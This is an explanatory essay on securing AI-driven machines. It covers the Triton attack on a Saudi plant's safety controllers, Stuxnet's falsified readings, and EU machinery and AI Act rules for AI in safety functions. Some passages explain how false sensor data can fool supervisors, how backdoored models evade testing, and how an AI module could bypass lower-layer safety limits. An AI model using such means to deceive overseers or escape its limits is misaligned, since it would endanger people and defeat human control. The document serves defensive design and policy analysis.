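A separate safety layer protects people only while it runs the program its engineers installed. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware that investigators later called Triton. Although the attack did not involve AI, it matters for AI-driven machines because engineers who cannot verify an AI module depend on the safety layer beneath it, and Triton targeted the plant's equivalent layer.

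### What a safety instrumented system does

A refinery's ordinary control system adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep temperatures and pressures on target. A separate safety instrumented system shuts down part of the plant when it detects dangerous conditions. E&E News, which identified the attacked plant as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea coast, compares the plant's safety controllers to a household circuit breaker because they act without human approval.

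Engineers keep the safety system separate from the control system because a fault in the control system may itself create the danger. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells designers to look for anything the two systems share, including power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff. It also recommends different technologies for different protective systems, and simple solutions over complex ones.

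HSE's figures can be used to estimate how much this separation reduces risk. Designers must not assume that an ordinary control system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. They typically assume that an operator fails to act correctly one time in ten when action is needed. Suppose every control failure is dangerous and the safety system fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the three failures are independent, they coincide about once in 114,000 years. Without the safety system, a control failure and an operator error would coincide about once in 114 years.

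These numbers are for accidental faults. An attacker can disable the safety system and then create the dangerous condition on purpose, so neither failure is random. The operator is then the only remaining protection, with a one-in-ten chance of failing even if the displays are correct.

### Two shutdowns in 2017

In June 2017, one of the safety controllers shut down part of the plant although everything seemed to be working. Specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and in a laboratory and found nothing very unusual. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the specialists blamed a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after seven days. The attackers kept their access for another two months.

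On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers started a shutdown. E&E News reports that the engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. This outage lasted 10 days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, by Idaho National Laboratory's estimate. Investigators then found the malware. The attackers had moved from the company's office network to the network that runs the plant, then to the safety system.

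The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) concludes that Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment against an employee of a Russian defence research institute. The indictment, which no court has tested, alleges that the attackers designed Triton to make the plant's systems run unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally".

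Disabling a safety system can cause an accident only if something also disturbs the process. US government analysts quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security point out that safety systems don't run the process, so a process that is working correctly carries on. Investigators believed the Petro Rabigh attackers had also breached the ordinary control system, so the attackers could probably have disturbed the process themselves. The worst outcomes would have been an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

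Each safety controller has redundant processors and compares the program code on them. When this comparison failed, the controllers put the plant into a safe state by shutting it down. The FBI attributes the mismatch to bugs in the malware.

The design partly succeeded, since a controller that stops when its processors disagree is safer than one that continues. But the check caught the attackers' mistake, and a version of Triton without the bugs might have stayed hidden until an emergency. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues note in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that researchers have since confirmed the malware's capability in test environments.

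The June shutdown was also a missed opportunity for human oversight. The specialists who examined the controller were looking for a broken part, not an intruder. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider a cyberattack when they investigate a fault.

A physical key protected some of the controllers. Someone had to turn it to "program" mode before the device would accept new code, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Staff had left other controllers in program mode permanently, and E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only those.

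### Stuxnet and false readings

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, had already shown that an attack on controllers could damage machines. Jeffries and colleagues cite reports that it harmed Iran's nuclear programme by changing the code that controlled centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Analysts found that Stuxnet also replayed readings from normal operation to the control room while it was damaging the centrifuges.

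The Iranian operators could have stopped the centrifuges but saw no reason to. They could have learned of the problem only from a source that Stuxnet did not control, such as the sound of the machines or a separate vibration gauge. The same applies to anyone who supervises a robot or a vehicle through a screen. The picture, the speed and the warning lights all come from the machine, so an attacker who controls its data also controls what the supervisor knows. Someone standing next to the robot can at least see directly what it is doing.

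### How corruption spreads through an AI-driven machine

*From bits to atoms* treats deliberate attacks and accidental faults together because they can have the same physical result. For example, an attacker's light pulse or a stray reflection can make a laser scanner miss an obstacle and cause a collision. But an attacker can choose the worst moment, corrupt several readings at once and keep each one plausible.

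At the lowest level of control on the Unitree G1 humanoid, a false sensor reading can make the spring-and-damper formula move a joint to the wrong angle. Suppose a joint is at its target of 0.60 radians, but an attacker makes the sensor read 0.10 radians too low. With the same illustrative values as before, the controller applies 10 newton-metres of torque. If nothing else loads the joint, it settles at a true angle of 0.70 radians, where the sensor reads 0.60. The AI module receives the same reading, which shows no error that would lead it to correct its target.

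If the sensor is correct and the attacker adds 2 newton-metres to every command on its way to the motor, the joint moves only 0.02 radians before the spring term cancels the added torque. Feedback can therefore correct a small change to an actuator command, but when a sensor reading is false, it reproduces the error in the joint's position. Reversing the command would be much worse, because the motor would drive the joint away from its target and the controller would respond with even more torque in the wrong direction. A monitor with an accurate sensor could detect that the joint was moving the wrong way, but it would have to intervene quickly.

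Altered firmware, the built-in software of a device, can be harder to notice than either. If someone raises the torque cap in a motor's driver from 50 to 150 newton-metres, the robot behaves as before until a command exceeds 50, so the first sign of the missing protection may be an injury. Altered firmware in a safety instrumented system can go unnoticed in the same way, because the system may go for years without having to act.

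Corrupted data that enters at the perception stage affects every layer below. *From bits to atoms* describes how false lidar signals can hide an obstacle and false satellite signals can shift a vehicle's estimated position. The planner then chooses a path that would be safe if the data were true, and the low-level controller follows it accurately. Checking the meaning of the instructions does not help, because an instruction such as "drive to the loading bay" is harmless. A geofence also fails if it uses the false position, since the vehicle can cross the real boundary while its computer still places it inside.

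The survey also counts cloud services as a layer of the machine, because they train shared models and send out software updates. A single corrupted update could reach a whole fleet. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that attackers can poison training data or hide a backdoor in a model, which works normally until a particular trigger appears. Tests that don't include the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

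The danger of a backdoor depends on which component contains it. A Simplex design already assumes that the AI module may issue the worst possible command, so a backdoor in that module adds little danger. A backdoor would be far more serious in a learned safety monitor, or in a learned balancing controller like the one on Figure's humanoid, because there may be no trusted layer left to correct the component's output.

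*From bits to atoms* recommends checking both whether an instruction is acceptable and whether each planned action is physically safe. It also recommends adding hardware that blocks unsafe commands at runtime. It finds that companies still tend to treat security as an afterthought.

### Limits on an AI module's control of its sensors

An AI module can also spoil its own data. Many cameras let software change the exposure, the signal amplification and which part of the image to read. If a robot's AI module set the exposure too long, a bright doorway could turn completely white in the image and hide a person standing in it. Later processing could not reliably recover the lost detail.

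*Artificial Tripartite Intelligence* (Choi, Park and Kim, 2026) proposes a fast layer beside the sensor that prevents such settings. It enforces limits on saturation, flicker and hardware stress within 10 milliseconds, "regardless of higher-level decisions". A second layer adjusts the camera continuously but must stay inside those limits. The larger models above can influence the adjustments, for instance by signalling that the image is too poor for their task, but they can't remove the limits.

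On a prototype camera with changing light and motion, recognition accuracy was 88 percent with the adaptive layers and 53.8 percent with ordinary automatic exposure. This suggests that the limits need not make the camera less useful, but it does not measure how well the limits would resist an attacker.

An AI module can still bypass such a limit in a lower layer if it has a command that changes the limit, or if the module's computer can rewrite the program that enforces it. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the EU's AI Act similarly calls for high-risk systems to have, where relevant, built-in constraints that they cannot override themselves. The Triton attack shows that the limit must also be protected from people with stolen access. The plant's safety controllers enforced their rules regardless of what the ordinary control system did, but they accepted new code from the network.

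### Physical protections and signed firmware

Devices without software are the surest protection against altered software. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves, spill barriers, and safety circuits built from relays (electrically operated switches). A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes a spring, so a false reading cannot keep it shut. On a robot, a mechanical end stop or a weak motor does a similar job.

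These protections are inflexible. A motor too weak to injure anyone may also be too weak for its job. Engineers have to rewire a relay circuit to change its rules, and someone has to inspect valves and stops for wear. A key switch costs almost nothing, but an engineer must walk to the controller for every update, which makes it tempting to leave the key in program mode. The FBI therefore recommends locked cabinets, regular checks of the keys and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in that mode.

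A device that needs updates can be protected with signed firmware. The manufacturer uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to each version, and the device rejects any version whose signature doesn't match. This stops outsiders from installing altered firmware as long as the key stays secret, but a valid signature doesn't show that the firmware is safe. A device that checks the signature only at startup would also miss later changes to its working memory, such as those Triton made.

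Signatures also slow urgent repairs, and old devices may not support them. Replacing old devices takes time. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI reported in March 2022 that older versions were still in use.

### One-way data links

A one-way link is hardware that lets data leave a protected network but not enter it. The FBI recommends one for any program that needs data from a safety system. An AI module outside the network could then use the readings to predict when a pump will fail, but an attacker who took over the module could not use the link to reach the pump.

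With a one-way link, engineers can no longer make repairs or updates remotely. They have to travel to the site or carry in files, which need checking. The link also rules out AI control from outside, such as Google's cloud-based cooling system, which needs a path in both directions. A two-way design has to rely on the local control system's own limits for protection, and the return path must not be able to change those limits.

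### Different sensors and a separate stop circuit

A second sensor helps against deception if an attacker cannot reach both sensors in the same way. A mechanical pressure gauge beside an electronic one is better than two electronic gauges on the same network. The benefit also depends on how the machine combines the readings:

| Rule for stopping | False readings needed to block a necessary stop | False readings needed to cause a needless stop |
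|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports danger | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors report danger | 1 | 2 |
| At least two of three sensors report danger | 2 | 2 |

The third rule resists both kinds of interference, but it requires an extra sensor, and three different types of sensor cost more to buy and calibrate than three of the same type. Their readings will also disagree more often, even without tampering. Needless stops matter because an attacker may only want to halt production. Triton's two accidental shutdowns stopped or disrupted the refinery for 17 days without damaging anything.

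A stop circuit outside the network lets people stop a machine when they no longer trust its computers. Pressing the button opens the circuit and cuts the power, so the stop doesn't depend on software. The circuit needs its own wiring, which is a burden on a large site and difficult on a mobile robot. It also suits only machines that are safe without power, which excludes a walking humanoid.

### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

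"Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The main official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, released it with seven partner agencies, including the NSA, on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

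The guidance warns that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies reason that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. The same document lists small predictive models inside local controllers as a present use, including for keeping equipment in a known safe state, so the warning does not rule out all machine learning near safety equipment.

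The agencies advise limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Keeping a person in the loop is practical for a cooling plant's setpoints but not for a tokamak's coil voltages. The agencies also suggest using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention, and they hold people responsible for functional safety whatever tools they use.

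Several recommendations from CISA and ASD's ACSC address weaknesses that Triton and Stuxnet exposed. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. They want staff to practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They also say that every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators should be able to switch off AI features built into suppliers' equipment.

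On 30 April 2026, NSA (2026) announced the agencies' joint guidance on adopting AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. In November, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, reported in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers were using AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences could respond. The report makes 18 recommendations to the US government.

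The December 2025 principles are advice, and many operators have yet to take more basic precautions. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that attacks had affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should not have been connected to the internet, or had a default password or no password at all. The experts' coalition wants CISA to set binding rules, though its proposal covers only equipment owned by federal agencies.

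Manual control may also be a weaker fallback than the guidance implies. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Petro Rabigh needed 10 days to restart after the August shutdown. A water utility facing a similar investigation could not close for that long. Relying more on AI would also give its staff less practice at running the equipment by hand.

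## European machinery law: how AI in a safety function is approved

The guidance on AI in industrial plants is advice, but a company that sells a machine in the European Union must meet binding safety requirements and affix the CE mark to show that the machine complies. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots but not cars, aircraft, military machines or equipment built for temporary laboratory research. How much outside scrutiny a robot needs depends largely on whether AI performs one of its safety functions.

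### A robot with a conventional speed limit

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes beside human workers. An AI module plans its movements, and a conventional controller keeps the arm below 25 centimetres per second, which the manufacturer found in its risk assessment to be slow enough for people to work nearby. The speed limit, unlike the planning, is a safety function, because the risk to the workers would rise if it failed.

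The manufacturer can assess this robot itself. The regulation requires an outside assessment only for certain categories of product, and a robot with a conventional limiter isn't in any of them. If the manufacturer buys the limiter as a separate safety controller, the supplier has to assess that controller first. The supplier can also do this without an outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards, the European standards that create a legal presumption of compliance.

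Even so, the manufacturer must meet detailed requirements, some of which make the conditions for good layering legally binding. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning, so the AI module may not raise its own speed limit. The control system must withstand foreseeable malicious interference. The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software and keep a log of each version of its safety software for five years after the upload.

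Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy have further duties:

- They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.
- Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and those records must last for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

A conventional controller can enforce the movement space by rejecting any target outside it. The task is harder to enforce, because the arm could pack a knife left on the conveyor without leaving its space or exceeding its speed. The duty to allow correction is also vague, because the regulation doesn't specify who makes the correction or how quickly. Engineers can rarely repair a single fault inside a neural network, so they would probably restore an earlier version or tighten the limits that the conventional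 controller enforces.

### A learned detector that stops the robot

The manufacturer now raises the robot's top speed to 2 metres per second and adds a camera with a neural network that detects people and triggers a stop. The arm moves eight times as fast as before and carries 64 times the kinetic energy, so it could seriously injure a person the network misses.

AI now performs a safety function, so the detection system falls into the regulation's strictest category. Every assessment route in that category involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. Because the detector is built into the robot, this requirement applies only to the detection system, and the manufacturer can still assess the rest of the robot.

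A conventional laser scanner doing the same job would be in a less strict category, where its maker can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The difference reflects how little experience engineers have with learned detectors. A product with a serious inherent risk belongs in the strict category if, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. The European Commission can move a type of product to the less strict category as the evidence improves.

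| | AI plans, conventional controller limits speed | Learned detector triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before sale | By the manufacturer | By a notified body for the detector, by the manufacturer for the rest |
| Movement space, decision records and correction | Required if the planner counts as self-evolving | Required if the planner or the detector counts as self-evolving |
| What the decision records cover | The speed limiter | The detector and any other software-based safety system |
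| High-risk under the AI Act | No | Yes |
| Extra AI requirements by August 2028 | No | Yes |

A retrained detector may still need the notified body's approval, even if the manufacturer planned the retraining from the start, because the body assessed a particular detector. Planned retraining is not a "substantial modification" under the regulation, which defines the term as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that makes new protective measures necessary. This exclusion of planned retraining resembles the American approach to planned changes in medical algorithms.

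### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The strict category covers safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Many manufacturers train a network once and do not let it change in use. Cristal Standards (2025), a blog on standards, argues that such a network still falls into this category, because its behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. It is at least as natural to read the phrase as excluding these networks, since their behaviour does not evolve after sale.

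Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving matters most for a detector that the manufacturer builds into its own robot. If it doesn't count, the robot drops out of the strict category and the manufacturer can assess everything itself. A frozen detector sold separately would then fall into the same category as the laser scanner, but its maker would still need a notified body until harmonised standards covered learned detection. The table assumes that a frozen network does count. A cautious manufacturer would do the same, because the main danger, a missed person, doesn't depend on whether the network is still learning.

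### What makes AI a "safety component"

The AI Act has its own test for high-risk AI in products. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product or the product itself, and if that product requires a third-party assessment because of risks to health and safety.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

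The learned detector is a safety component because of its purpose, whereas the planner's status depends on the layers beneath it. If the speed limit makes every wrong movement harmless, a planner failure endangers nobody, so the planner is not a safety component. Without the limiter it would be one, even though its purpose is only to pack boxes. The manufacturer's evidence that the limiter works is therefore also evidence about how the law should classify the planner. In the first robot, the planner would not be high-risk even if it were a safety component, because the robot needs no third-party assessment.

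### What the Digital Omnibus changed for machinery

Without the Omnibus, both laws would have applied in full to the second robot, and the AI Act's rules for AI in products would have started on 2 August 2027. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 August 2028. Rules for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as some uses in critical infrastructure, start on 2 December 2027.

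The Omnibus also moved machinery into a category of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Act still determines whether the robot's AI is high-risk, but the technical requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the Parliament and the Council. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

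*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, concludes that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. This simplifies approval but creates an interim period, because a notified body must assess the learned detector from January 2027, while the specific AI requirements may not apply until August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

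The move may also leave a gap in human oversight. The delegated acts don't have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Machinery law could therefore require robots to be designed so that a trained person can oversee them, but not require factories to provide that person, although workplace-safety law may require that.

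### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the requirement for human oversight. It will reach machinery only through the delegated acts, whose wording may differ, but it will apply directly to high-risk AI in products that stay under the AI Act, such as medical devices. This is what each clause could mean for the robot with the learned detector:

| Clause | Requirement | Possible measure on the robot |
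|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | A display shows whom the detector has found |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks, especially those that remain after other safeguards | Staff look for situations in which the detector misses people |
| 3 | Measures match the risk, autonomy and setting; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the user | A built-in speed cap and a daily detection test |
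| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and spot anomalies | Instructions give the detector's range and lighting limits |
| 4(b) | Overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI | Training includes examples of missed people |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The display distinguishes "nobody there" from "view blocked" |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can override its output | Staff switch the robot to its slow mode |
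| 4(e) | Overseers can interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | An emergency stop |
| 5 | Two people confirm matches by certain biometric identification systems | Not applicable |

Clause 4(d) needs care when the AI performs a safety function. An operator who overrides a stop because the robot seems to have stopped for no reason might restart it beside someone they can't see. Pilots caused a similar problem when they overrode early versions of the F-16's ground-collision system. The European Union's machinery rules already address this problem. When someone disables a protective device for a particular task, the machine may make dangerous movements only while a person holds down a control, and only under conditions that reduce the risk. If the machine can't meet these and related conditions, it needs other protective measures.

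### The standards beneath the law

The law requires safety functions to work but gives engineers little detail on how to show that a neural network meets this requirement. *AI at work* (2021) found that the main functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, did not address the specifics of AI. A 2020 report on trustworthy AI referred engineers to classic devices such as light barriers for safety-critical functions.

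The ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, goes further. It sorts AI by its role in a safety function into six "usage levels":

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on a factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | The learned detector triggers a stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network reports that a safety scanner's lens is dirty |
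| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to write the stopping program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function without automated decisions | An AI tool helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The planner often pushes the arm against its speed limit |
| D | Outside the safety function and reliably isolated from it | The planner runs separately and cannot affect the limiter |

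The difference between levels C and D matters for the first robot. Suppose the speed limiter fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If the planner exceeds the limit once a day, an uncontrolled movement gets through about once in 27 years. If a retrained planner exceeds it 100 times a day, one gets through about every 100 days. The limiter is the same in both cases, but people depend on it 100 times as often with the retrained planner. Separate computers would not prevent this, so the planner's behaviour also needs controlling before it can count as level D.

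TR 5469 also sorts AI by how far engineers can verify it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary evidence. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A short learned formula with a clear physical basis might be in Class I. A large network that detects people from camera images would be in Class II at best, and a manufacturer who wants to use it at level A1 has to provide evidence that the existing standards do not require.

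According to the report, some functional-safety standards explicitly forbid AI, and continual learning undermines earlier verification. The report's control measures include switching and supervision similar to those in Simplex.

TR 5469 gives guidance without setting requirements, which the series that will succeed it, TS 22440, adds. According to DIN's project listing for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, engineers should use Part 1 together with the existing functional-safety standards. BSI says the series also considers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Following TS 22440 would not by itself create a legal presumption that a machine complies, since only harmonised standards and the Commission's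 common specifications do that. The Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on standards harmonised under the AI Act until machinery has its own.

### Two approaches in aviation

ASTM F3269, a standard from the American organisation ASTM International, uses runtime assurance to make a complex function acceptable on an aircraft. The first version, from 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. As in Simplex, a trusted monitor can switch from the complex function, which may be a neural network, to a trusted recovery function. Most of the safety evidence concerns the monitor and the recovery function, and an aviation authority still has to accept this evidence for a particular aircraft.

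For the factory robot, this approach would support the first design, in which an unverified planner sits above a conventional limiter. It helps less with the second, because a monitor that checks for missed people needs its own way of detecting them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts more weight on the learned component. Its 2024 guidance introduces "learning assurance", evidence that the training data cover the intended conditions, that the training process was sound and that the finished model performs as required. The guidance covers AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, and models that stay frozen once approved. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, also only for these two levels, not for more autonomous systems. EASA also accepts runtime assurance, through monitoring and backup functions, to reduce the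 remaining risk, but this does not remove the need to examine the training.

EU law is less demanding for aviation than for machinery in one respect. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, whereas the new machinery rules must reflect those requirements and provide a consistent level of protection.

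### Do the rules keep useful AI out of safety functions?

Critics can argue that these rules will lead a cautious company to choose the first robot's design even when a learned detector would protect people better. The first robot's manufacturer can approve it alone, while the second robot requires a notified body and, by 2028, must also meet further AI requirements. A light curtain can't distinguish a worker from a box, and a laser scanner that sweeps at ankle height may miss someone leaning over a table.

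The first reply is that learned detectors are not yet reliable enough to justify equal treatment. The National Academies found that learned components have significant error rates and fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their training favours common cases over rare ones. A person crouching under a conveyor is a rare case. An outside assessment is a reasonable precaution before such a detector becomes the only protection at 2 metres per second.

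This reply is weaker when the detector is an extra safeguard. Suppose a conventional scanner misses one person in 100,000 and a camera would catch nine out of ten of those. If nothing else makes both devices fail, adding the camera reduces the misses to one in a million. TR 5469 puts additional protection of this kind at level C, provided the risk is acceptable without it. But the camera's purpose is to protect people, so it probably falls into the strict legal category, which would mean extra work that a manufacturer could avoid by leaving the camera out.

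It could also describe the camera as a way to reduce unnecessary stops. The Omnibus lets the provider determine the intended purpose, and if the camera failed while the scanner still worked, this would not obviously endanger anyone. Companies therefore have a reason to present a safety improvement as an efficiency feature, which nobody outside the company would need to check. A lighter assessment for learned safeguards that only add protection and can never cancel a stop would remove most of this incentive. The Commission can move categories between lists, but it would have to define such safeguards carefully.

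### Can the overseer act in time?

The other criticism is that Article 14 assumes a person can intervene before harm occurs. A slow person may take 1.42 seconds to press a stop button. In that time, an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 2.8 metres, which could be more than its reach. Watching the display wouldn't help much either, because when the detector misses someone, it produces no alarm or other output for an overseer to question.

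Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to suit the risk and the setting, and allows the provider to build the measures into the machine. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Human oversight can therefore include a built-in speed cap or a decision not to use the detector in poor light.

Machinery law sets more realistic expectations of people. It requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them, and does not require a stop where it would not reduce the risk. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", the kind of task that Uber gave its test-car operators. Where possible, users must be able to test safety functions themselves. For example, a worker who moves a test dummy past the camera each morning can find a fault that nobody could notice by watching the robot run.

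These replies show that a manufacturer can comply sensibly, but Article 14 doesn't require it to compare the time a person needs to intervene with the time available before harm. A company could satisfy much of the text by installing a stop button and training an operator, even if the operator had no realistic chance of preventing an injury. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, that covers transferring control and verifying that a system is controllable. The delegated acts for machinery could draw on it by requiring manufacturers to measure the time needed and the time available, and to provide an automatic safeguard wherever the person would be too slow.

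People overseeing the robot over weeks or months also need better access to its records. The regulation requires the robot to keep data on its safety decisions for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. This provision gives factory staff no right to the data, even to check how often the detector has nearly missed someone. The AI Act's rules on logs and monitoring after sale could improve access, depending on how the Commission writes them into machinery law.
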